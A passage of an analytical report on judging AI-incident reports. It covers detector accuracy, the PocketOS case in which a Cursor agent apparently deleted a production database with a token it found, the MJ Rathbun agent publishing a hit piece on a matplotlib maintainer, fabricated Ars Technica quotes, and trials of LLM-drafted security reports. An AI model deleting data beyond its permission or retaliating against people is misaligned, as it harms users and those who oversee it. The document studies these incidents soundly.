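Short passages also give a detector less evidence. Jabarian and Imas tested passages under 50 words, and Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of the human ones, depending on the genre. It missed 22% of the short news items that Claude Opus 4 wrote, though this was probably two items out of nine. GPTZero missed 44% of the same items. California's "short and plain statement" of an incident could easily be under 50 words.

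Authors who want to hide their use of AI can run the text through a paraphraser or a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites AI text to look human. When Jabarian and Imas tested a humanizer called StealthGPT, Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer passages, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres. In the hardest test by Russell and colleagues, with 30 articles that OpenAI's o1-Pro wrote and humanized, Pangram caught 90%, GPTZero 47% and the free detector Binoculars 7%. The Decoder reports that Pangram says version 4 of its detector catches 98.83% of text from 13 common humanizers. Even so, a "human" verdict from any of these products is much weaker evidence than an "AI" verdict.

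### Edited text and single passages

Elena Vicario, who directs research integrity at the publisher Frontiers, wrote an article herself, had a model polish it, and then had people edit the result. 张 reports that when *Nature* ran the article through the detector Pangram, an older version of the tool scored it 100% AI and version 4 scored it 96%. The company explains that the percentage combines verdicts on segments, each of which may look like AI, human or mixed text. A score of 96% means that nearly all of the article resembles AI writing, not that a model supplied 96% of the content. Vicario says the ideas were all hers.

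Definitions differ on how much editing makes a text AI-written. Desai and colleagues used collections that label any human text passed through a model as AI prose, and in one of them the lightest edits change a median of 2% of the words. Pangram applies its label only above a certain amount of change. If an engineer lets a model fix a few commas, the text is therefore AI prose by the first definition but human prose by the second. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) suggests that AI editing also leaves a less regular trace than AI writing from scratch, although the word "notably" was 27 times as common in its AI-edited texts as in human ones.

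The result can also depend on where a passage begins and ends. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) says a reader accused him of using AI in an old essay. Pangram scored a section of about 300 words as 100% AI, then scored the whole essay of about 5,000 words, including that section, as 100% human, both with high confidence. When deBoer cut the section into smaller pieces, Pangram scored the pieces as human too. He says no model wrote or edited any of the essay. *Nature* also found that a passage could score differently alone than inside its article. The ROME flag concerned one passage of a long paper, so it would help to know how the software divided the paper.

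### Human readers

Some people can spot AI text very well, but most who think they can are wrong. Russell and colleagues paid readers to judge articles, half of them written by a model given the title and subtitle of a real article. Four readers who rarely or never used language models for writing correctly identified 57% of the AI articles and mistook about half of the human ones for AI, which is close to guessing. They rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average.

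Five readers who often used language models for writing were far better at identifying AI-written articles than inexperienced readers, without training or feedback. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles. They looked for formulaic structure and words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". The inexperienced readers were suspicious of any rare or fancy word and of a neutral tone, which incident reports are supposed to have.

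Individual experts were less reliable than the group. One identified none of the 30 humanized articles as AI-generated, and another mislabeled 23% of the human-written articles in the same batch as AI-generated. A commenter who says that a report "sounds like Claude" is also judging alone, usually with no record of how often they have been right. The articles also came from 2024 models, so readers who learned to recognize those models' habits may need to learn those of newer models.

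### The dispute over reliability

Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, still describe detectors as not accurate or reliable enough. Whitcomb thinks that the detector Pangram works and that a lot of the anger at it comes from people it has caught. They are partly discussing different products and different errors, since a detector that almost never flags human writing as AI-generated can still miss a lot of AI-generated text.

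They also disagree about what average accuracy implies about a single case. In *Pangram is not an oracle*, Emily (2026) asks what a claim of accuracy means for a tool's output on one text, a prize-winning short story. Even if a detector falsely flags only one human text in 10,000, screening a million of them would produce 100 false accusations. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, says that she wrote a sample entirely herself and that a prospective client rejected it after several detectors flagged it. Low error rates make any one such complaint less likely to be true, but some must be true, and those writers have no easy way to prove it.

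A commenter in the argument over the ROME passage objected on more theoretical grounds that no classifier can perfectly separate human writing from model writing, because people and models have sometimes written the same snippet. This is true of short phrases, but the objection is much weaker for 500 words, because a person and a model are very unlikely to write the same long text. The test results support this.

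The LessWrong moderator who defended Pangram in that argument conceded that they had no way to verify whether any of its flags on the site were false positives. This is a serious gap because the site usually cannot check an author's denial of using AI, so its experience mainly shows that Pangram agrees with what moderators already suspected. The moderator replied that undisguised LLM text is not hard to recognise with a little practice. The experts' results in Russell and colleagues' study support that, and there the researchers knew who had written each article.

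Detectors also give conflicting results outside the laboratory. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* compares Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles. Pangram labelled 500 of the articles AI, and GPTZero labelled 108 of those 500 human. The comparison cannot show whether GPTZero missed AI text or Pangram mislabelled human text.

In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, Requarth objects that four Pangram employees co-wrote that newspaper study, which brought the company a lot of attention. One author of the paper by Desai and colleagues also works at Pangram, and Jenna Russell, who led the study of human readers, later co-wrote the company's report on version 4. But Jabarian and Imas, who declare no conflicts of interest, also found almost no false positives. There is a strong case for believing Pangram's "AI" verdicts on long English prose.

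### From a flag to the event

Suppose a database receives 1,000 passages from incident reports, 300 of them LLM-drafted, and a detector correctly flags 95% of those, or 285. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags seven of the 700 passages that people wrote, and about 98% of its flags are right. If the rate is 10%, it wrongly flags 70, and about one flag in five is an error. If the detector caught only a fifth of the LLM-drafted passages, as Pangram did with Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, about a quarter of the passages it didn't flag would be LLM-drafted.

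To connect this to the truth of the reports, suppose also that each passage comes from a different report and that 100 of the 1,000 reports are false. Models drafted 40 of the false ones and 260 of the true ones. (These figures are invented, like the others in this example.) If the detector's errors have nothing to do with whether a report is true, the results are as follows:

| Detector | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Flags that are right about authorship | Flagged reports that are false |
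|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, 10% false positives | 285 | 70 | 80% | 12.4% |
| Catches 95%, 1% false positives | 285 | 7 | 98% | 13.2% |
| Perfect | 300 | 0 | 100% | 13.3% |

Before the detector is run, the chance that a report is false is 10%. A flag from the poor detector raises this to 12.4%, and a flag from the perfect one raises it to 13.3%, because even the perfect detector flags 260 true reports and 40 false ones. A better detector matters a great deal to the 70 people wrongly accused of using AI because of the poor one, but it hardly changes the chance that a flagged report is false.

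Translation is the clearest example of a correct flag that is not evidence against a report. A model writes the English wording whether it is translating a witness's accurate account or inventing an incident for a hoaxer. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that the documentation for Pangram 4.1 excludes AI translations from the product's scope. In May, Pangram said that it was looking for ways to model and report such text, and that false positives had risen slightly for human writing translated with Google Translate.

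Newer tools try to identify whether a human or an AI supplied a text's ideas, as well as who worded it. Desai and colleagues used a simple prompt to ask general-purpose models about a text's ideas and prose separately. GPT-6.1 Sol was right about the ideas 90% of the time, compared with 87% for IdeaLens, a purpose-built detector. On a smaller sample, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 97%. Such a tool would probably classify the translated report as human ideas in AI prose, and the invented one as AI throughout. But a hoaxer who gives the model his own plot has also supplied human ideas, so his report could be classified the same way as the translated one. And when a model summarises genuine logs that nobody has read, it chooses the claims and their order, so a tool could classify an accurate summary as AI throughout.

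## Two disputed accounts of agent misconduct: PocketOS and matplotlib

Nobody outside Alibaba could check the ROME report, so readers argued about its wording. Two other stories of misbehaving AI agents drew similar arguments in early 2026, and more evidence about both came out later. In one, a company founder blamed an agent for deleting his database. In the other, a volunteer programmer wrote that an agent had publicly attacked him after he turned down its code. A news site covering that dispute then quoted him as saying things he had never said or written.

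### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS sells reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software to rental businesses, mainly car rental firms. On 24 April 2026 it lost its production database, the live one its customers depend on. The next day its founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He blamed the AI coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and wrote that the deletion took nine seconds.

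According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. It hit a mismatch in login credentials and set out to fix it by deleting a "volume", or block of storage, at the hosting company Railway. This required an API token, a sort of password that lets one program send commands to another, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete storage. With one command, the agent deleted the production data and, Crane believed, the recent backups.

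Many readers thought a language model had drafted Crane's post, which does not mention how he wrote it. A few doubted the whole story. One found no trace of PocketOS online and suspected the post was designed to make people angry, until another reader found an earlier brand name and company news going back to 2021. One reader called the story unlikely in a FreeBSD forum thread with the same title as the post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

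Railway then gave its own account on its blog. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that the request had a valid token and that Railway's system carried it out. He added that deletions requested by programs took effect at once and could not be undone, while customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds. Railway has since added the same delay for requests from programs.

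Railway's confirmation is good corroboration because Railway keeps its own records, which Crane does not control, and had reasons to play the incident down. Crane had called Railway's failures "arguably worse than Cursor's" and said that he had contacted lawyers. The confirmation should count for far more than any suspicion about the prose of Crane's post.

Railway, however, could confirm only that a request arrived and that the volume disappeared. A request from an agent looks much like one from a script or a person using the same token. When Abdelwahab writes that the agent found the token on the user's machine, or that it "decided that deletion was a reasonable step", he is presumably relying on PocketOS. So the claim that matters most to AI safety, that an agent did this without being asked, is probably true but still rests mainly on Crane's account. The best evidence would be the full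 Cursor session, with every instruction and command in order, but Crane's post includes only the final command and the agent's later explanation.

### Crane's account of the causes

Crane's explanation of what went wrong proved less reliable than his report of the deletion. He quoted Railway's documentation as evidence that it kept backups in the same volume as the data. The newest backup he could restore was three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. Crane thought that either the answer was no and Railway was working out how to tell him, or it had no real means of recovery.

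According to Railway, neither was right. Abdelwahab says the company also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who haven't set up their own. The deletion had made backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, but the company recovered all of PocketOS's data. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* also notes the recovery. Crane's customers did spend that Saturday handing over cars without booking records, but the data he described as permanently lost was restored within days.

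Crane was half right about the tokens. He claimed that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including one limited to a single project, and says that PocketOS's token was of the broadest kind. But he concedes that Railway's setup steps didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access, which is close to Crane's complaint that nobody warned him. Abdelwahab also doesn't mention a token that can only manage domains, which is what PocketOS wanted.

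Some of the post's weaknesses are visible without Railway's account. Crane quotes a reply from Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", and later complains that Cooper has not responded publicly. Perhaps the reply was private, but Crane doesn't say so. He also objects that the API never made the agent type DELETE to confirm. Several programmers found this baffling, since APIs are meant for programs and an agent could supply the word as easily as the command. One said he had built APIs with a two-step deletion, so the idea isn't absurd. Both oddities could have come from a language model padding out a founder's notes or from a founder who had been up all night.

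The post's larger omission is PocketOS's own part in the incident. It has long sections on the failures of Cursor and Railway, but none on the decision to leave a powerful token where an agent could read it, or on the lack of a recent backup with another company. Readers noticed this at once, without needing to know who had written the sentences. Crane also describes Cursor's Plan Mode, which is supposed to stop an agent from changing anything until the user approves, but he doesn't say whether it was on, which only he can answer. A reader later quoted a message on X in which he said it was. That would make Cursor's failure considerably worse, so it is strange that he left it out.

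Later accounts repeated Crane's version of the causes. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) states that the agent deleted "all backups", and a report in the AI Incident Database presents the claim about tokens as fact.

### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent began its reply by repeating, in capitals and with an expletive, a project rule never to guess, then wrote, "and that's exactly what I did." It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked or read Railway's documentation, and had violated "every principle" it was given. Crane presented the reply as better evidence than his own opinion, calling it "the agent on the record, in writing."

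It is a much weaker record than that phrase suggests. A language model answers such a question by continuing the text in front of it. If Crane asked in the same session, as the reply suggests, that text included the rules, the commands the agent had run, and a user's question about a disaster. An apology that matches the commands to the rules is a natural continuation, and the model could write one even if the agent had made nothing like a guess before the deletion. The Verge told its readers to be skeptical of the details because some of them came from the chatbot.

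That doesn't make the whole reply worthless, because its statements differ in how a reader could check them:

| Statement in the agent's reply | What could confirm it |
|---|---|
| Nobody had asked for a deletion | The instructions in the session |
| The rules forbade guessing and destructive commands | Cursor's instructions and the project's own rules |
| The agent had not read Railway's documentation | The list of pages and files it opened |
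| Staging and production might have shared a volume | PocketOS's settings at Railway |
| The agent guessed that only staging would be affected | Possibly any reasoning text saved before the command, but nothing written afterwards |

The possible shared volume is the most useful item, and Crane does not discuss it. If the two environments shared storage, a careful person cleaning up staging could have made the same mistake, and PocketOS would be partly at fault for how it arranged its systems. An investigator should check this, as they would an anonymous tip.

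Crane also read more into the reply than it contains when he wrote that the agent listed its safety rules and admitted to breaking every one. The reply quotes two rules and then lists four mistakes. One rule covers destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the agent had not broken that rule as written. The agent extended the rule by arguing that deleting a volume is "far worse", and the rule's author would probably agree.

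Readers disagreed about how far to discount such explanations. Some said that every AI confession is fake. Others replied that people are also unreliable about their motives, and cited Roger Sperry's experiments on patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated. Those patients could confidently explain their actions even when the speaking half of the brain had no information about the real cause. One reader mentioned Anthropic's experiments on introspection, which suggest that models have some access to their own internal states. But even if models often explain themselves correctly, this reply may not have been correct. It responded to a leading event and used the word "guess" straight after quoting a rule against guessing. Such confessions are also familiar. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that an agent from the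 company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025 and then apologised for "a catastrophic failure on my part".

A better way to study the cause is to run the task again. A reader in the FreeBSD thread suggested doing this in a sandbox, an isolated test system, with fake production data as bait. Someone with the original session could restore the same files, rules and token, run the agent a hundred times and count the deletions, then change one thing at a time. If the deletions stopped once the credential mismatch was removed, that would be better evidence of the cause than any apology. Harmless results would not clear the agent, though, because models vary from run to run and a rare failure may not recur.

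### An agent attacks a matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib is a free Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026 an account named MJ Rathbun, which presented itself as an AI agent, submitted a small change to speed up the code. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, rejected the change because the project requires a human who understands any new code to take part in the contribution. He had also set that task aside for beginners to learn from.

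The account responded with a blog post titled *Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story*. In it, the account searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, speculated that he felt threatened by AI, and accused him of prejudice. In his first reply, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh begins by saying that an agent "autonomously wrote and published" the attack. He is less sure further down, where he writes that "more than likely" no human had told it to.

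Outsiders had little evidence of whether MJ Rathbun was acting autonomously. It appeared to run on OpenClaw, free software that lets anyone set up an agent on their own computer, give it a personality in a file called SOUL.md, and leave it to work. No company hosts these agents, so outsiders could not ask one for logs. The code request, the blog and the comments all went through ordinary tools on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers work, and a person can use the same tools. People had also posed as agents before. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* describes "clearly human activity" on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents. 404 Media concluded that there was no way to know whether MJ Rathbun was an autonomous agent or a person pretending to be one.

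The prose doesn't show whether the agent acted alone or on its owner's instructions. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought the pull request was clearly AI-generated and took the quick, linked response to its closure as a sign of autonomy. Shambaugh saw the usual marks of LLM writing throughout the blog. Both were very likely right that AI wrote the text, but an agent would have produced that kind of text either on its own or after its owner typed "write something angry about this man".

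The difference matters a great deal to safety researchers because an agent that retaliates on its own is evidence about how models behave when someone thwarts them, while an agent that follows an order to harass someone is a case of misuse. Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – More Things Have Happened*, argued that the difference is small for everyone else, because either way one person can now harass thousands. He has a point about the harm, but his argument doesn't help classify the incident.

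The attack was also partly accurate. Shambaugh had closed the request because an AI agent submitted it, but the post was wrong about his motives and included some invented details. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to the attack without his reply or the original discussion. The post's author openly claimed to be an AI, which evidently did not put those readers off.

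### What the operator's statement settled

The account kept running for six days after the attack, and then a person came forward anonymously as its operator. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* summarises the operator's statement, and Shambaugh's fourth post, also in the AI Incident Database, quotes it at length. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several providers so that no one company saw everything it did. The operator had told it to blog often and mostly sent it short messages, such as "respond how you want". After the attack drew complaints, the operator's only advice was to "act more professional".

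The statement appeared on the agent's blog, so its author had access to it. That makes it very likely that MJ Rathbun had a human operator and that the operator wrote the statement. It is much weaker evidence that the operator stayed out of the attack. The operator had an obvious reason to deny involvement, gave no name, and supplied no record of the messages. The SOUL.md file in the statement largely matches one that the agent had posted, and Shambaugh counts this as support. But both versions appeared on the blog, which the operator could write to, so the match is not independent evidence.

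The denial is garbled. As Shambaugh quotes it, the operator writes "I did not instruct it to attack your GH profile" and then "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The rest of the statement makes it almost certain that the operator left a "not" out of the second sentence, which as written is an admission. Shambaugh treated the spelling errors and wandering style as signs that a person had written the statement, and they probably are. A denial written by a model would have been cleaner but no more trustworthy.

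Better evidence came from the account's activity on GitHub. The account worked for 59 hours without a real break, including the code request, the attack and an apology. No single person sits at a keyboard that long, so software must have done most of the work. In an interview for *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (Weiss, 2026), Shambaugh said the attack took up only one or two of those hours. He acknowledged that someone could have steered the agent for part of the time.

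Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that there was no agent. He had listed much evidence against his favourite explanation, including that a cryptocurrency named after the agent appeared within two hours of the story spreading, though he thought strangers had probably created it. His 75% seems reasonable, perhaps a little high given how much it depends on an anonymous person's word. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) says only that the agent "allegedly" published the post.

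Prose style was more useful on the narrower question of who wrote the agent's personality file. The file calls the agent "a scientific programming God", tells it not to "stand down", and urges it to champion free speech. It also includes the line "Don't be an asshole." OpenClaw agents can edit these files, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. Shambaugh guessed that the operator had written the misspelled lines and that the agent had added some of the smoother ones. Style was relevant here because he wanted to know who wrote the lines, but it was weak evidence.

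### The invented quotations in Ars Technica

On Friday 13 February the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about the attack, bylined Benj Edwards and Kyle Orland. It attributed several remarks to Shambaugh's blog that did not appear there, including a warning that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". Shambaugh said publicly that he had not spoken to the site or written the words, and Ars took the article down. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates the removal two days later, but 404 Media says it happened that same Friday, and a staff message that a reader copied under Shambaugh's second post supports the Friday date. The later date is when Ken Fisher, the editor-in-chief, said in an editor's note that an AI tool had generated the quotations.

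Edwards took responsibility. Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* gives the fullest version of Edwards's explanation. He said he was working from bed with a fever and tried an experimental tool, built on Anthropic's Claude Code, to extract exact quotations from his sources for an outline. The tool failed, so he asked ChatGPT to help find out why. He came away from that exchange with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, which he mistook for an exact quotation. Ars fired him later that month.

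Shambaugh suspected instead that a chatbot had failed to open his post, because his blog blocks AI programs from reading its pages, and had made up plausible quotations. Both accounts could be partly right, since Edwards doesn't say what text ChatGPT received. The false quotations sounded like Shambaugh. He had worried about attacks that remain in public records and about agents that nobody can trace to an owner, so a reader who knew his views had little reason to be suspicious.

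Edwards insisted that he and Orland had written the article's text themselves. If that is true, an accurate detector would have classified the article as human-written. The fabricated quotations were AI text, but the two that 404 Media and Shambaugh reproduce are only 35 and 31 words long, and detectors are least reliable on passages that short. A detector could also have flagged the wrong lines, since an article about MJ Rathbun would naturally quote the agent, and those quotations would be AI-written but accurate.

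A label would not have helped much either. By Edwards's account, the article as a whole was written by humans, so an "AI-written" label would have been false, and an accurate label would have reassured readers. Ars already banned unlabelled AI-generated material, but Edwards did not know he was using any. Searching Shambaugh's post for each quotation would have exposed the problem in a few minutes.

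### Where suspicion of the prose would have led

A reader who trusted human prose and dismissed LLM prose would have gone wrong in a different way with each text:

| Text | Probable source of the wording | What suspicion of AI prose gets right | What it gets wrong or misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crane's post | A model, in many readers' opinion | His claims about backups and tokens needed checking | The deletion was real |
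| The agent's "confession" | A model | It is not a record of a motive | Several of its details are checkable |
| The attack on Shambaugh | A model | A person probably did not compose it | A person may still have ordered it, and its stated reason for the closure was true |
| The operator's statement | A person | Nothing, since it looks human | The central denial is unverified |
| The Ars Technica article | Its two authors, according to Edwards | Nothing, since the prose was human | The quotations were invented |

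Suspicion was most useful with Crane's post, where it would have led a reader to look harder at his explanation of the causes. Even there, it would have helped little in identifying which parts were wrong, because the mistaken passage about backups is written in the same style as the broadly correct passage about the missing confirmation step.

The cases also differ in who held the evidence. Railway could confirm the deletion, and anyone could check the quotations against Shambaugh's blog. The messages between MJ Rathbun and its operator, which would show whether anyone ordered the attack, were on the operator's machine, and only the operator had a reason to hide them.

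## Incident reports and databases written by language models

Corporate security teams can compare AI-written incident reports with careful human ones, because they keep records of each incident and their analysts write it up anyway. Nobody could make that comparison for the ROME or PocketOS incident. Security teams at Google and Cisco have both published trials of AI drafting.

### Google's trial with security analysts

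*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) used 50 incidents, including phishing, malware and leaked credentials, that Google's security team had closed in 2022 and 2023. Each incident had a ticket with the original alert, technical details and the analyst's running comments, as well as a short summary that an analyst had written at the end. The researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a fast and cheap Google model, each ticket without its summary and asked it to write one in two or three sentences.

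In the study's first experiment, 15 of the 18 participating analysts read tickets and chose the better of two summaries, one written by a human and one by an AI, shown in random order. They preferred the human summary in 61% of the 211 comparisons and the AI summary in 39%. They reported factual errors in the AI summary in 42% of comparisons and missing details in 35%, but reported factual errors in the human summary in only 4%. In 41% of comparisons, they credited the AI summary with relevant details, many of which the human author had left out.

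All 50 incidents were real, and the errors in the AI summaries concerned how serious they were and what people had done about them. One summary implied that malware had been blocked before it ran, when its first stage had run. Another said that a project's owner was working to improve security, which was not in the ticket. The prompt may have encouraged the second error, because it required the model to stick to facts but also to describe what was being done to resolve the incident and what came next. A model without that information may invent something plausible. A reporting form with a box for "corrective action" creates the same risk.

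One analyst complained of "many hallucinations" in a summary that a person had written, apparently believing it was the AI's.

In the second experiment, analysts edited 75 AI drafts and wrote 67 summaries from scratch. They corrected at least one factual error in 59% of the drafts, and the median edit changed 27% of the text. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, but the difference could be due to chance. Two other analysts compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries. They preferred the edited draft in 77% of 150 comparisons and the original in 11%, and called the rest equal.

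The 77% is easy to overinterpret, because the original authors may have been busy with the next incident, while a second experienced analyst was paid to improve each edited draft. A fairer test would have compared the edited drafts with the 67 summaries written from scratch in the same study, but the researchers report no such comparison. The two judges also gave preferences and did not count the remaining errors. Still, an AI draft corrected by an informed person can evidently be at least as good as what a security team normally produces. The 42% is weak evidence about current models, since Gemini 1.5 Flash was already old when the study came out.

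### Cisco's trial

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, tested newer models on a longer document, a technical report. When staff gave ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini raw notes, the models wrote polished reports that often contained significant inaccuracies and strange conclusions. The conclusions could also change between runs. Given the same notes on a data breach, a model might recommend resetting every password in the company on one run and only some of them on the next.

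The team did much better by splitting the job into small prompts, each with a fixed template and a named source. It tested this approach on a report about a tabletop exercise, in which a client's staff talk through an imaginary attack. From the results, the team predicted a 50% cut in drafting time, even counting the editing and the tenth of the report that a person still had to write. Three reviewers who didn't know that AI had written the report all praised it, and one remarked on how few typos it had. But the test measured writing quality, and the inaccurate early drafts had looked polished too.

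When the team edited several sample reports in one session, material from one report's notes turned up in another, even after someone had deleted the first set of notes from the project. Such an error is unusually hard to spot because the detail is true of a different case and uses the right vocabulary. The team concluded that each prompt needed a fresh session. It also had a model proofread a full report. The model caught misspellings, but it invented grammar mistakes and missed real ones. Its success rate was below 50%, and its findings changed from run to run. The test covered grammar on 2025 models, but it gives little reason to trust the same model to check the facts.

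Cisco chose a tabletop exercise partly because the author could check the resulting report at a glance. The team noted that a forensic report is full of timestamps and file paths that are difficult to verify by hand. A report on a misbehaving AI agent is much more like a forensic report than a tabletop one.

### Hochstein's argument

Lorin Hochstein, who blogs about how complex software fails, thinks the difficulty of checking incident reports is a reason not to let models write them at all. In *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* (Surfing Complexity, 2026), he accepts using a model for the tedious work of gathering the data but objects to having it write the report.

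One problem with incident reports written by language models is that nothing visibly fails when a report written after an outage gives the wrong cause. By contrast, people find out whether a model's code works when they run it, and if a model misdiagnoses an outage in progress, the system stays broken.

The other is that investigators come to understand an event by writing about it. Someone who has to explain in their own words how one failure led to the next will notice when the evidence for a step is missing. A model can write an explanation without that evidence, perhaps by inventing a connection between two systems, and a reader who doesn't know those systems will find it plausible. Hochstein adds that the model won't talk to the people involved, and that an author who wanted to save effort is unlikely to put much into checking.

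One of Google's analysts described the same benefit, saying that writing a summary forced them to step back and confirm that they had answered the original questions and that everything made sense.

*Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk by Palcuie, an Anthropic engineer who keeps Claude running, gives an example of the kind of mistake Hochstein fears. Claude's servers save intermediate work in a cache. If they lose it, they have to process many prompts again, so requests roughly double just as errors appear. When shown the graph, Claude responds that demand has risen and the company needs more servers. Palcuie has corrected it six or seven times, and he says a new colleague would believe it at once. In a written report, the same mistake would appear as a fluent paragraph about insufficient capacity.

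Hochstein is rather generous to human authors in this comparison, though. Their reports aren't tested automatically either, and many are written reluctantly. Palcuie admits that he used to hand the job to junior engineers who had played a small part in an incident, supposedly for their education, and that it was always a chore. If the realistic alternative is a thin report or none, readers may learn more from a corrected AI draft. Reports are also tested slowly in other ways, since colleagues can compare the timeline with the logs, and an incident whose cause was misdiagnosed tends to recur.

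Investigators can also keep some of the thinking while a model does most of the typing. Palcuie's team tells Claude to insert a "todo for a human" wherever it is unsure, and the report isn't official until people have dealt with every one. This is the best answer to Hochstein, but it works only where the model recognises its own uncertainty, which Claude did not do with the cache. Palcuie finds Claude generally weak on root causes, because it settles on one cause when there were several, and he has seen "a loss of truth" when unchecked reports spread through a company. A sensible division would be for the model to assemble the timeline, which Hochstein already mostly accepts, and for the investigator to explain why things happened.

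Palcuie's low opinion of Claude's diagnoses may soon be out of date. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a system that investigates failures in the company's tools for building and testing code. Half of its first analyses arrive within 14 minutes of the start of an incident, and the quickest identify a root cause in four minutes or less. But these failures are of the kind that Hochstein exempts, since a fix based on a wrong diagnosis usually leaves the build broken. An explanation of why an agent deleted a database can't be checked as quickly.

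### The officer who turned into a frog

Some errors in AI-written reports are obvious without checking. In December 2025, the Utah television station FOX 13 reported in *Ribbit ribbit!* that an AI-generated police report said an officer had turned into a frog. Police in Heber City were testing Draft One, an Axon product that drafts police reports from body-camera audio. The Disney film "The Princess and the Frog" had been playing in the background, and the software treated its dialogue as part of the incident. "That's when we learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports," a sergeant told the station.

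The story of the Heber City officer turned into a frog may have come from another department. Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) reports that the city's police chief, Parker Sever, told it to the City Council in late October about the West Jordan department, where his son-in-law worked. In his version the television was showing "like, 'Harry Potter'". By the newspaper's dates, Heber City's own trial began only in early November. Both departments may have had the same kind of error that autumn, but it seems likelier that a story about West Jordan became one about Heber City in the retelling. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) repeats FOX 13's version, and so does the AI-generated text in OECD's *AI Police Report Error Claims Officer Turned Into Frog in Utah*. The OECD text adds that the passage went into "an official police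 report", although FOX 13 doesn't say that anyone filed it.

The software could have made a plausible error in the same way. If the television had been showing a crime drama in which a character said, "There's a gun in the car," the software could have attributed the line to the driver, and the report would have seemed ordinary. Sever told the Park Record that supervisors check each report for completeness and accuracy, but this one would have looked complete, and someone would have had to replay the recording to find the error.

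An officer's memory may not be much protection against errors in an AI-drafted report. Fortune (2024) quotes an Oklahoma City officer who called an AI draft "100% accurate", although it mentioned a car's colour that he did not remember hearing. The colour may well have been right, but he could not have confirmed it from memory. David Ferguson, who directs Utah's association of criminal defence lawyers, warned in the Park Record that officers may absorb such details and later testify to them. An officer could then sincerely testify to a software error, and cross-examination might not expose it.

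Omissions are even harder to notice. The Justice Department's COPS Office describes an AI-drafted report of a conversation between a victim and someone who spoke no English. The report included only the victim's words. In a disputed Texas case, 404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock to Search* found that a deputy had used Draft One to summarise a discussion of whether any charges were possible. The two-sentence summary may be fair, but outsiders cannot check it because the sheriff's office has refused to release the footage.

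Draft One has an optional setting that plants obvious errors in each draft, so that officers have to read it before they can continue. The sheriff's office in Summit County, Utah, considered this setting essential, but found that making the corrections used up much of the time saved, and dropped the product. Heber City had the setting turned off, and Sever had not heard of it. Planted errors show whether an officer has read the draft at all, but they are a poor test of whether the officer would catch a less obvious error, such as the one about the gun in the car, because an officer can find the planted errors by skimming.

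Claims about time saved depend on how much checking is done. Sever said in KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (May 2026) that a report that used to take an hour now takes about 10 minutes. The ACLU (2024) cites a randomised trial in another police department in which officers with the software wrote reports no faster than those without it.

### The OECD's explanation of the wrong events

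Some machine-written errors in public databases of AI incidents are easy to miss. The OECD's entry on ROME, the Alibaba agent said to have mined cryptocurrency, has an accurate enough title and summary. But the AI-generated explanation of why the event counts as an incident never mentions ROME, Alibaba or mining. It refers instead to a wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot, agents that deleted emails against orders, outages at Amazon's cloud service, and toys that shared explicit information. The model seems to have based the explanation on a news round-up in which ROME was one item among many.

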